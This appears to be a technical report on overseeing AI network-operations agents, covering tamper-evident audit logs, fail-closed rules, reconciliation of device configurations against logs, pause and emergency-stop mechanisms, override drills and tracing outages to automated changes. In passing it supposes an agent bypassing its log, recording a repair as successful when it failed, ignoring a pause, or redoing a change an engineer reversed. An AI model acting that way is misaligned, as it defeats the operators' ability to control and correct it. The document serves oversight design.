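Merkle trees already protect the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe public logs of these certificates, which anyone can search for suspicious ones. The logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate, though they can't stop an authority from issuing it. The eventual aim is for browsers to reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would force authorities to log them all. A company could borrow this idea by placing a gateway in front of its network devices and having it forward an agent's command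 only if the command comes with proof that the log has stored it.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues wrote *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* with software suppliers in mind, but it extends the approach to signed statements in general. The IETF published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against the service's rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed proof that the log contains the statement, and anyone with the service's public key can verify it offline. In the standard's example, the proof for a log of eight entries has three hashes. The issuer can register a hash of a document instead of the document, so a company could use an outside service without revealing its network configuration.

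The formats for AI agents are less settled. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed more than a dozen drafts about recording agents' actions or authority, all submitted by individuals. A company can build on the published architecture now, but these formats are likely to change.

None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. Birkholz and colleagues explain that registering a statement proves only that its issuer made it. The agent's "resolved" entry for the 02:14 change would pass every test described so far, because the agent did write it and nobody has changed it since.

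### Writing the intention before acting

If an agent disables a link and crashes before logging the change, the log will contain no sign of it. Databases avoid this problem with write-ahead logging, which means recording an operation before performing it. An agent can do the same:

1. It writes the exact command and the pre-state to the log.
2. The log server confirms that it has stored the entry permanently.
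3. The agent sends the command to the device.
4. It logs the device's reply and the result of its own check.

If the agent crashes after step 2, the log contains an intention without a result, so an engineer knows which device to inspect.

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that builds the whole agent around such a log. One program consults the language model and writes intended actions to the log, others vote on them, and a separate program carries out only those the log shows as approved. Each program can write only certain types of entry, so a company can prevent the program that proposes changes from approving them.

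Recovering from a crash is harder for agents than for databases. A database's log entries have a fixed structure that lets it complete or undo an interrupted operation, but an agent may have been running a program it had just written. LogAct uses a language model to inspect the environment and work out how far the action got, though Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean recovery. Recovery is easier for a network agent with a short allow list, because it can check whether interface 1/7 is up and compare that with its state before the change. The agent's log entries should name the intended final state, because it can safely repeat "set 1/7 to disabled", whereas repeating "switch 1/7 to its opposite state" would turn the link back on.

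### Refusing to act without a log

An agent fails closed if it makes no changes to the network when it cannot log them. Smith and Pai require this in section 10 of their draft, which restricts the agent depending on which of its components have failed.

| Level | Condition | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every component is healthy | Everything its rules allow, including changes |
| 1 | It cannot reach the language model | Monitor, detect faults and send alerts |
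| 2 | It cannot send notifications | Monitor, detect faults and log them |
| 3 | It cannot write to the audit trail | Keep a local log only |
| 4 | It cannot collect measurements | Shut down safely |

Only level 0 permits changes. The agent also uses the audit trail to count its recent actions, so without the trail it cannot determine whether it has reached a rate limit. In that case, the draft recommends assuming it has.

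Two of the consequences seem undesirable. At level 3 the agent stops detecting faults, although it could still alert people without changing the network. If storage fails between a change and its check, the rules would also stop the agent from rolling the change back. A confirmed commit avoids this second problem because the device restores its old configuration by itself.

Failing closed can also stop the agent from repairing a fault while a log server is down. A server that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. If the agent makes 400 changes a day, that would delay about 146 changes a year. Many of these would be minor, and engineers could still make the urgent ones by hand. Two such servers would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year if their failures were independent. But a single network fault could cut the agent off from both servers just when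 the network needs repair, so adding a second server doesn't fully solve the problem.

Letting the agent act without a log would be worse, because an attacker could disconnect the log server first and then misuse the agent without leaving a record. It would be better to keep a second log on storage close to the agent and forward its entries when the connection returns. This seems compatible with the draft, which requires working storage but only suggests sending copies elsewhere. Until the connection returns, nobody outside holds a copy of the latest hash, so the company could restrict the agent to easily reversible changes and set a time limit, such as an hour. The draft would still require the agent to stop if it could not notify anyone, which is likely in a severe outage.

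### Comparing the devices with the log

An engineer, a forgotten script or an attacker may change a device without using the agent's log at all. Finding these changes requires a second account of what happened, from a source that the agent doesn't control. Doğru proposes this for databases, comparing the database's own activity counters with the log of the software that controls access to it. For network changes, the second account is the configuration on each device, and the comparison, called reconciliation, could work as follows:

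1. A separate program with its own read-only account copies every device's configuration each night.
2. It compares each copy with the previous night's and lists every setting that differs.
3. For each difference, it looks for a log entry with the same device, setting and new value, written between the two copies.
4. It also looks for logged changes that do not appear on the device.

Matching log entries to changes by device alone would not be enough, because one entry for a switch would then account for any number of other changes to it. Step 4 can reveal an agent that logged a change as successful when the device never applied it, but it will also flag changes that someone reversed the same day.

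Nightly copies of the configuration miss temporary changes, such as an uplink that an agent disables at 02:14 and an engineer restores at 03:30. Some devices number their configuration changes, which helps to detect the ones the copies miss. If the log contains changes 20870, 20871 and 20873 from one switch, change 20872 is missing. Port restarts may not receive a number, so the program should also check the devices' own event logs.

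Coverage is the share of observed differences that have a matching entry. Suppose the program finds 10,000 differences in a month and matches 9,940 of them:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{9{,}940}{10{,}000} = 99.4\%$$

Nian and colleagues define a similar measure, the action coverage rate. They measure the detail in each record separately, because an entry can prove that a change happened without containing enough information to reconstruct it.

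The team should start on the other 60 with the differences that could do the most harm, such as those in firewall filters, user accounts and logging settings. The device's records of who logged in and what they typed will often provide the answer. The investigation might end like this:

| Finding | Differences | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An entry exists but falls seconds outside the period | 25 | Check both clocks before accepting the match |
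| An engineer typed the command | 15 | Ask for the reason and add an entry marked as late |
| A software upgrade rewrote the setting | 10 | Write a rule that excludes this difference in future |
| The agent's account made the change | 6 | Pause the agent until someone finds out why the entry is missing |
| No explanation | 4 | Pass to the security team |

The six changes made from the agent's account with no log entry matter more than the overall percentage. Write-ahead logging should prevent such gaps, so even one means that the agent bypassed the log, the log lost an entry, or someone else used the agent's account.

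Clock errors can produce false alarms. Doğru reports a case in which a logged action looked unlogged because its entry was timestamped three seconds before the period under review. Doğru's draft classifies such cases as undecided and forbids counting them as matches. It also forbids presenting a missing entry as proof of a break-in, because a failed log server leaves the same gap.

Every exclusion rule raises the coverage figure, and a rule written carelessly or dishonestly could hide the changes an auditor is looking for. The team should therefore report how many differences each rule removed. It should also avoid software that automatically reverses unmatched changes, because one of the 15 typed commands may be an emergency repair that is keeping a site online.

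## Overriding the system by hand

When staff notice the failing payments at 02:55, they may want to stop the agent before they know whether it caused the trouble. Stopping it would prevent further changes but would not restore the uplink, so staff need a way to undo changes as well as a way to stop the agent.

| Override | What it does | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause changes | The agent makes no changes but still monitors and sends alerts | Staff suspect the agent, or have maintenance planned | The agent's own software has to obey |
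| Emergency stop | Ends the agent's program | The agent ignores a pause or behaves unpredictably | Monitoring and unfinished checks end too |
| Withdraw credentials | Devices refuse the agent's account | Someone may have taken over the agent | Open sessions may continue |
| Narrow the allow list | Removes one kind of action | One remedy keeps going wrong | An invalid edit has no effect |
| Freeze one site | Blocks automated changes from every source at that site | A local outage, or programs in conflict | Staff may overlook one of the sources |
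| Manual reversal | A person restores the pre-state | Staff know which change did the harm | The agent may repeat the change |

Pausing the agent is usually the best first choice because an unnecessary pause does little harm: faults go unrepaired for a few minutes until a person gets to them, as they did before the company had an agent. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, recommends interventions that end automatically after a set time or event, so that nobody forgets to switch the automation back on. That suits Herrmann's example of a self-parking car that waits for children to pass. On a network, an agent that resumed in the middle of an engineer's repair could make things worse, so an hourly reminder to the engineer seems safer than an automatic restart.

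An emergency stop has to work even when the agent does not respond. Smith and Pai suggest standard process signals such as SIGTERM, but a program can ignore SIGTERM or respond slowly. SIGKILL ends the program regardless. If 200 devices each run their own agent, staff also need one command that stops all 200.

Disabling an AI agent's account may not affect a session that is already open, because NETCONF cannot ask a program to log in again during a session. Killing the session is not enough on its own, because the program can reconnect. Enns and colleagues note in the NETCONF standard that removing the user from the central login server helps prevent this, but does not work everywhere, for example where programs log in with SSH keys. Staff should therefore disable the account, delete the agent's keys from the devices, and only then kill its sessions. If the agent works through a controller,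 staff need to remove its access there, because it reaches the devices through the controller's account.

Narrowing the allow list is the most precise override, but a typing mistake can defeat it. Under the draft, an agent that receives invalid settings must reject them and continue with the previous ones. An engineer who edits the list should therefore check which policy version the agent is using, because the agent may still be able to take an action the engineer believes they removed.

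### Who may stop the agent

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" using a stop button or similar procedure. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that such wording leaves open the hard decisions, including who may press the button, what evidence they need, and what counts as safe. Of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop or resume afterwards.

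"Safe state" needs a definition because halting an agent can leave a network broken. If the agent halts at 02:55, the uplink stays off and payments keep failing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls an agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects.

Many people should be able to stop the agent when a mistaken stop would do little harm. Anyone on shift could pause it without asking, while an emergency stop or a site freeze might need the duty manager. But broad authority doesn't ensure that anyone will act. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A named person on each shift should therefore be responsible for pausing the agent,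 even if everyone has permission.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80%. In the incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, mostly the technical means was missing rather than the legal authority. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because an incident that is stopped promptly may never enter such a collection.

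### What the draft requires

Section 3 of Smith and Pai's draft lets a person revoke the agent's authority at any time, with immediate effect. The agent may not delay the revocation, ask for confirmation or attach conditions. It must provide an emergency stop, a pause, a way to reload its settings, and a way to reset its picture of normal network behaviour. Each mechanism must keep working if another fails.

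Such independence is hard to achieve inside one program, because if the agent freezes, its pause function and settings reload may freeze too. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to build overrides outside the agent's reasoning, with system-level privileges. A gateway between the agent and the devices could provide such an override by blocking the agent's commands whenever staff have set a "paused" flag that the agent can't alter. Withdrawing the agent's credentials also works without its cooperation, though the draft does not list this among its mechanisms.

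Section 3 also explains that an agent that can't notify anyone is limited to monitoring because nobody could step in if a repair went wrong. However, the notification channels include syslog and ticketing systems, which accept messages even when nobody is reading them. A company that wants to be sure someone is paying attention could require a person to acknowledge a message at the start of each shift, and pause the agent if nobody does.

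Section 11 lists when the agent must call for help. It must do so when:

- the language model recommends it
- the agent has used up its retries, or has reached its hourly limit with faults unresolved
- a proposed action is too risky to take without approval
- routes are reconverging
- the agent has rolled back a change
- one of the agent's components has failed.

The message has to describe the problem, the actions already taken and their outcomes, the model's analysis, the recommended next steps, the device's current state and the urgency. A useful message about the 02:14 change might read: "Backup link 1/8 on sw-12 is full and discarding packets. Agent disabled 1/7 at 02:14 because of packet errors. Re-enabling 1/7 restores capacity but brings back the errors. Urgent." The message should also explain how to pause the agent, which the draft doesn't require.

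None of the listed triggers would have made the agent call for help, because it had recorded a successful repair. A company should add a trigger for any fault that follows one of the agent's own changes, even if the fault is on another link. It should also group messages by incident, because one cut cable can make routes reconverge on dozens of routers, and the agent on each router will call for help.

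### How many changes happen before the stop

The number of changes an agent makes before a person stops it depends on its rate and on three delays:

$$N = r \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

Here *r* is the rate of changes, and the delays are the times people take to notice a problem, decide to stop the agent and carry out the stop. Suppose they total 41 minutes. An agent working steadily at the draft's maximum of 20 changes an hour would make

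$$20 \times \frac{41}{60} \approx 14 \text{ changes}$$

A controller that sends 10 changes a second would make

$$10 \times 41 \times 60 = 24{,}600 \text{ changes}$$

At four minutes each, one engineer could review the 14 changes in about an hour, but reviewing 24,600 would take 1,640 hours. Faster staff would not solve this, because the controller could still make 6,000 changes in ten minutes, and staff would have to stop it within 1.4 seconds to hold it to 14. Being able to stop an agent by hand therefore helps little without a rate limit. Where a controller needs to work at such speeds, software has to stop it, for instance by halting all changes as soon as payment tests fail.

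The figure of 14 assumes evenly spaced changes, but an agent could make all 20 in the first minute. If the limit resets every clock hour, an agent could make 20 changes just before three o'clock and 20 just after, so the limit should cover any 60-minute period. Together, 200 agents working steadily at the maximum would make about 2,700 changes in 41 minutes.

The sum gives the number of changes but doesn't measure the harm they caused. A single change caused the 02:14 outage, so no rate limit would have prevented it. The number of failed payments depended on how quickly someone noticed the outage.

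A delay of 41 minutes is not especially pessimistic. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% expected to do it within an hour, and 7% expected to take longer. Among European respondents, 21% said they could do it within half an hour. Many auditors would not know how to halt a system that a colleague runs, so the 56% may overstate the ignorance among people who run these systems. But the question covered only halting, and in the 02:14 case most of the delay came before anyone suspected a network fault.

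### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went offline for about six hours. The outage shows how a change can remove the access engineers need to reverse it, although no AI agent was involved. Facebook (2021) published an account the next day.

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private backbone of fibre-optic cables. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity took down all of its connections. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. A Meta reliability engineer's talk about the incident is titled *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Draining a router means taking traffic off it.

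An automatic rule then made the outage worse. Smaller facilities housed the DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numeric addresses. Each facility stopped announcing its DNS servers to the internet if it could not reach the data centres, because that normally meant its own connection was faulty. With the backbone down, every facility did this at once, and nobody outside could find the DNS servers, although they were still running. A cap on how many facilities could withdraw at the same time might have kept name lookups working, but the data centres would still have been unreachable.

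Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres through the usual network or the separate emergency network. Many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working because they depended on DNS. The company sent people to the data centres, but strict security slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access.

Once the backbone was back, restoring every service at once could have overloaded equipment from electrical systems to data caches, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. Facebook had practised bringing services back gradually in "storm" drills, which simulate the loss of a service, a data centre or a region, but it had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

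Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth the slower recovery. That may be right, but outsiders can't fully assess it. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the audit tool, the company declined to add to its post. The post also doesn't explain why the emergency network failed.

### A separate way in

Out-of-band access lets engineers reach network devices without relying on the network those devices carry. Each device has a dedicated management port or serial connection, linked to a small separate network with its own internet line or mobile connection. In-band access uses the same links as ordinary traffic. During the 02:14 outage, an engineer connecting in-band could be sharing the overloaded backup with payment traffic, and might wait several seconds for each command or lose the session.

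Section 5 of the draft protects this access from the agent. The protection covers management interfaces, loopback interfaces (virtual interfaces whose addresses engineers often use to reach a router) and anything the operator lists. A resource that matches any of these is protected, whatever the model advises and however severe the fault. The company has to list any ordinary uplink that carries in-band management traffic, or let the agent disable it only when another route to the device is working.

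An out-of-band network can still share a login server, DNS server, power supply or cable duct with the production network. Engineers should therefore keep a list of the devices' numeric addresses, and each device should have an emergency account that works without the login server. The agent should have no access to the out-of-band network, so that it can't break that route. The only convincing test is to disconnect the production network at one site and try to log in through the out-of-band network.

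### Changes that come back

If an engineer re-enables uplink 1/7 at 03:00 and packet errors reappear, the agent may disable the link again. Section 3 of the draft forbids any automated action that overrides a person's configuration change, but the agent first has to recognise the change as a person's. The draft's ban on retrying a remedy does not help, because it applies only after the agent has called for help, which it did not do at 02:14. The agent could also treat the returning errors as a new fault. The limit of three actions a day on one target would stop it, but only after two more interruptions.

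Pausing the agent before reversing its change avoids this. A hold lasts longer. It blocks the agent from changing any setting that a person has changed, until someone releases the hold. *Partial Lock Remote Procedure Call (RPC) for NETCONF* (Lengyel and Bjorklund, 2009) defines a lock that stops other programs and command-line users from changing part of a device's configuration. The lock ends with the engineer's session, though, so closing the laptop would release it. A hold that lasts overnight has to be in the gateway or the agent's rules.

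Two automated controllers can also repeatedly undo each other's changes. For example, suppose two wireless access points share a load equal to 75% of what one can carry, so each runs at 37.5%. An energy-saving program turns one off because both are below 40%. The other then runs at 75%, so a capacity program with a limit of 70% turns the first back on. Both rules are sensible, but together they switch the access point off and on indefinitely. Lowering the energy-saving threshold to 35% would solve the problem, since the remaining access point would then never exceed 70%.

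Researchers studied this problem long before language models. *Coordination of autonomic functionalities in communications networks* (Combes, Altman and Altman, 2012) models self-adjusting network functions as control loops and works out when several can run in parallel and remain stable. The problem is still open for today's more varied controllers. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews mobile networks in which separately developed applications adjust the same radio settings. Most existing remedies in these networks are fixed rules that block one application's action or restore old settings after performance has fallen.

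*Carbide* (2020), a system that combines several routing programs, uses damping, a technique from internet routing. Each switch between programs adds a penalty of, say, 1,000 points, and the penalty halves every five minutes. Above 3,000 points, the system ignores further switches until the penalty falls far enough. If the access point above changed state once a minute, the fourth change would bring the penalty to about 3,300 and end the cycle. Damping may leave the access point stuck in the wrong state, so the system should also alert a person, who can freeze the site and decide which program to overrule.

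### Stopping halfway through a change

Stopping the agent can leave a change unfinished. Suppose it is adding ten permitted addresses, one at a time, to a firewall filter that blocks everything else. If someone stops it after six, the other four stay blocked. Enns and colleagues warn that a partly complete filter can leave a device insecure or unreachable.

Killing the agent's session aborts operations in progress but generally does not undo changes already made. A correction to the NETCONF standard in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2019) keeps this rule, with an exception for confirmed commits. Restarting the device does not reliably undo a confirmed commit, because the device may continue the provisional change after the restart if the agent set the commit's timer to outlast the session.

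The best protection is to prepare the whole edit in a draft configuration and commit it in one step. Juniper Networks' *Terminate a NETCONF Session* says the company's devices discard uncommitted changes when a session ends, so ending the session before the commit leaves the live filter unchanged.

A change to many devices can still end up half done. If the agent has updated 120 of 200 switches when it stops, every switch has a valid configuration but the site has two different policies. Staff can compare the changes the agent logged as planned with the configurations on the devices to find the remaining 80, then finish the change or reverse it. An ordinary pause could give the agent up to perhaps 30 seconds to finish the device it is working on, but an emergency stop should take effect immediately.

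### Engineers who are out of practice

To take over from an agent, people need knowledge that they acquire by doing the work the agent now does. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Operators who only monitor a process lose their skills, but they have to take over when something is wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge suspected that automated plants were relying on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

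Bainbridge's argument about losing knowledge applies to network engineers, though her argument about losing the fine timing needed to steer a chemical process by hand does not. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An engineer who has not moved traffic between links for two years may have forgotten that the backup link has less capacity. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it. An agent that keeps moving traffic off failing links might hide the problem until no spare capacity remains.

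Operators who ran industrial plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An engineer woken at night to override an AI agent doesn't have that time. If the agent makes 20 changes an hour, it could make 10 more while the engineer spends 30 minutes trying to understand the network. The engineer should pause the agent first and investigate afterwards.

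Bainbridge's remedy was for operators to take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, to practise on a simulator. A network team could put the agent in dry-run mode for one shift a month and repair minor faults by hand, then compare its proposals with their own decisions. For rarer faults, they could practise on an emulated copy of the network. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators may need more of this training as the agent needs help less often.

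### Rehearsing an override

Few organisations practise stopping their AI systems. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that 12% of respondents have a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, describes a study by theCUBE Research in which four of 25 technology and security leaders had tested an AI or agent incident. This agrees with ISACA's result but adds little to it, because the firm did the study for its own conference and even a random sample of 25 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 6% to 35%. One of the firm's analysts makes the more useful point that restoring an agent does not reverse the records and transactions it has already affected.

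A drill needs a harmless fault that looks real. Someone outside the responding team could use the agent's account to disable a link that carries only test traffic, without telling the responders when. An observer then records the times, as in this invented example:

| Event | Time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Link goes down | 10:00 | |
| Someone notices failing test payments | 10:12 | 12 minutes to detect |
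| The person on duty decides to pause the agent | 10:19 | 7 minutes to decide |
| The devices refuse the agent's commands | 10:21 | 2 minutes to act |
| Test payments succeed again | 10:33 | 12 minutes to recover |

An agent making 20 changes an hour would have made seven in the 21 minutes before the pause. A faster stop button could save at most two of those minutes, so this team should improve its alerts first. The "act" delay ends when the devices reject the agent's commands, not when someone clicks "pause". The observer should send harmless test commands from the agent's account to confirm that the devices reject them, and check whether other copies of the agent are still running.

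Later drills should be harder. The person on duty might not answer, the agent might ignore the pause, or the stop might come halfway through a change to 20 switches. At least one drill should cut off the production network, a kind of failure that Facebook had not rehearsed, so that the team has to use its out-of-band access.

The team should also practise restarting the agent. A paused agent may have saved up proposals based on old measurements, and it should discard them instead of applying them all at once. It can then return in dry-run mode, with a short allow list, before it regains full permissions. If someone uses the draft's reset of "normal" behaviour while payments are still failing, the agent may learn to treat the overloaded backup as normal.

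## Tracing an outage to an automated change

After the staff pause the agent at 02:55, payments are still failing, and the network may not be the cause. A faulty release of the payment software or a problem at a bank would look much the same to customers. The staff can trace the outage in five steps:

1. Establish when the harm began.
2. List every change in the period before it.
3. Rank the changes by timing and reach.
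4. Test the leading candidate by reversing it, or by repeating it in a copy of the network.
5. Find out why the agent chose the change and why no check stopped it.

The last step can wait until morning if the staff save the evidence, because they can restore service without knowing the agent's reasons.

### From the first failed payment to one change

Staff noticed the problem at 02:55, but the payment log can show when it began. Suppose the payment system times out requests after 30 seconds and logs the first timeout at 02:14:47. That request started at 02:14:17, five seconds after the agent's command. But few customers were awake, so the first failed payment could have come minutes after the damage. In that case, the backup link's count of discarded packets would give a better time.

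The list of changes should include the agent's log, software releases, scheduled jobs, suppliers' work and any unlogged differences found on the devices. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of severe incidents and deployment faults for another 13.2%. A recent change may therefore well be the cause, but nearly half of those incidents had other causes, such as failed infrastructure.

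An invented list for the 02:14 outage might look like this:

| Change | Time | Reach | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent disabled uplink 1/7 on switch sw-12 | 02:14:12, 5 seconds before the first failed request | Every payment | 1 |
| Engineers released new payment software | 23:00, over three hours before | Every payment | 2 |
| Agent restarted a camera port on another switch | 02:13:50, 27 seconds before | One camera | 3 |
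| Script edited a firewall filter | 02:31, 17 minutes after | Some payments | Cannot have started the outage |

If the staff ranked the candidates by timing alone, the camera port would come above the software release. Some changes do harm only later, such as a setting that a router reads only when it restarts. If testing rules out every candidate, the staff should look at earlier changes.

Before re-enabling the uplink, the staff should save the packet counts and link loads, because re-enabling it will change them. If payments recover within seconds, the disabled uplink was very probably the cause. Disabling it again would strengthen the evidence but interrupt more payments, so it is better to repeat the change in an emulated copy of the network. The copy can use scaled-down figures, such as 6 Mbit/s of traffic over a 5 Mbit/s link.

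Reversing a change can also fail to restore service, even when staff have found the right one. In a metastable failure, a brief disturbance causes an overload that sustains itself after the disturbance ends. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a program waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retries up to 30 times. A short period of heavy processor load makes requests time out, and the retries keep the system too busy to answer. If payment terminals retried like this, restoring the uplink might not help until someone limited the retries.

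Recovery doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. In tests by Clark and colleagues, AI agents fixed between 22% and 62% of failures after an incorrect first diagnosis. Some matched a familiar symptom to a standard remedy without understanding the cause, and others corrected themselves when the failure persisted.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted much of the internet for most of a day. The automation was conventional software with no AI model, but it changed live settings without approval, and tracing the fault took several stages. This outage is separate from an AWS incident in which the role of Amazon's Kiro coding agent is disputed.

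The fault affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records that direct programs to its load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently in separate groups of data centres, so that one can continue if another fails.

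The outage began like this:

1. An Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one in force, then started updating DynamoDB's addresses one by one.
2. It fell far behind because other Enactors kept blocking its updates.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its own old one. Its check was out of date by then, so it did not prevent this.
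5. The other Enactor ran a clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into force.

This removed every numeric address for DynamoDB in the region. A DNS lookup returned no error, just an empty answer.

The Enactors could not repair the empty record. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-made transcript of a talk by DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, explains that each update also had to save a pointer to the plan then in force, so that an operator could easily roll back to it. Because that plan was gone, the pointer had no target and every update failed.

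| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's main address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS state as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key tools |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 5:30 AM | Some load balancers start to show more connection errors |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects failing load-balancer health checks |
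| 9:36 AM | Engineers disable automatic failover, which ends these errors |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers turn automatic failover back on |

Finding the source took 50 minutes. According to Howard, hundreds of alarms went off in the responsible team alone. One of them pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers took 15 minutes to find it among the rest. The DNS records also had long random identifiers for names, which software handles easily but tired people struggle with. Many of the repair tools relied on the Enactor, the broken component.

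The engineers had identified the broken component at 12:38 AM. Yan Cui, a software engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, calls the DNS failure "the first symptom, not the root cause". By 5:38 AM the engineers had disabled the automation in every region but still did not know the exact sequence of events that had caused the failure. They had a tested fix by 22 October.

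### Failures that followed the repair

The outage continued after DNS was restored. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had gradually lost its claims on them. At 2:25 AM it tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the claims expired before it could finish. This overload sustained itself, much like the retries in Clark and colleagues' example. Engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system at 4:14 AM, and the system recovered by 5:28 AM.

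New servers then came into use before their network settings arrived. Their health checks alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers kept removing equipment and putting it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service and left some applications without enough for their traffic. Turning off the failover at 9:36 AM brought all the healthy equipment back into service.

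An engineer who started from the load-balancer errors and listed the previous hour's changes would have missed the original cause. The DNS record had become empty almost six hours before those errors began, and by then it had been healthy again for three hours. To find the cause, the engineer would have had to follow the dependencies backwards from the failed health checks to the missing network settings, then to the delayed server system and the database it needed.

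The failover made a mistake similar to the agent's at 02:14 by removing equipment that seemed faulty without checking that the rest could carry the load. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way.

### Four parts of a cause

Separating the trigger, the latent defect, the wrong decision and the missing safeguard is more useful than calling the agent "the cause" of the 02:14 outage, because that label would leave the undersized backup link in place for the next fault. The trigger is the event that started the sequence, and a latent defect is an existing weakness that had not yet done visible harm.

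| Part | 02:14 outage | DynamoDB failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Packet errors on uplink 1/7 | Unusual delays in one Enactor |
| Latent defect | A backup link too small for the traffic | A check that the Enactor made only once, and updates that failed when the active plan was missing |
| Wrong decision | Disabling 1/7 without checking the backup's capacity | Replacing a newer plan with an older one, then deleting it while in use |
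| Missing safeguard | No payment test after the change | No rule against deleting the active plan or leaving an address record empty |

Each part needs a different repair. For the 02:14 outage, the team could replace the failing optic, upgrade the backup link, give the agent the capacity figures and add a payment test. The payment test may be the most valuable, because it would also catch mistakes with other causes. Howard similarly says that the least helpful reviews at Amazon conclude only that engineers should fix the bug and add a test for it, although the next bug will be different.

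### Records that would have shortened the search

After the AWS outage, engineers had to line up the timing of events across megabytes of logs from three systems. Howard says that people had added lines to these logs over the years for various purposes, so together they were a poor audit trail. From his account, the following records would probably have helped most:

| Record | What engineers could have seen quickly |
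|---|---|
| Plan numbers in the names of DNS records | The main address pointed to a very old plan |
| The time of each check and of the update that relied on it | The delayed Enactor had relied on an old check |
| Whether a plan was in use when the clean-up deleted it | The clean-up had deleted the active plan |
| The reason for each failed update | The rollback pointer had no target |
| A correlation identifier for each plan | The order of events across all three systems |

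An AI agent's checks can also go out of date, for example while it waits for a language model's reply, so the agent should repeat important checks just before it acts.

### Replaying an agent's decision

To find out why an agent chose a change, engineers can give its model the same prompt again, but one replay may produce a different proposal even if the log is accurate, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Replay works well for a script, which gives the same output for the same input.

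*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) ran three agents three times on each of 200 network troubleshooting tasks. In 8% of agent-task pairs, scores on a 0-to-1 scale differed by at least 0.5 between runs. The agents chose their own queries, so small differences early in a run could grow.

One replay provides little evidence about whether a model makes a rare mistake. If a model proposes a certain action 10% of the time it gets the same prompt, ten independent replays will all miss the action 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and 30 will all miss it 4% of the time.

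Replay is more informative when engineers change one thing at a time. They could run the 02:14 prompt 50 times as recorded and 50 times with one added line, "backup link 1/8 can carry 5 Gbit/s". If the model proposed disabling the uplink 46 times without the line and 3 times with it, the missing capacity figure would explain most of the decision. This comparison is stronger evidence than the model's stated reason because it shows how the output depends on the input.

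The provider may have replaced the model since the outage. Replaying the prompt on the new version shows what the agent would do now, which helps prevent a repeat but does not explain the original decision. A company that wants to replay decisions up to a year later needs either a contract that keeps the old version available or a model it runs itself.

Several agents can also cause an outage together, as the two Enactors did. Each Enactor behaved normally by its own rules, so replaying one alone would not have revealed the problem. Replaying both would reproduce the failure only with the right timing, and Howard says a test could run a million times without hitting that sequence. His team used an AI assistant to help build a mathematical model of the system that software can search for harmful sequences of events. The original design turned out to be correct, but the code had gradually departed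 from it.

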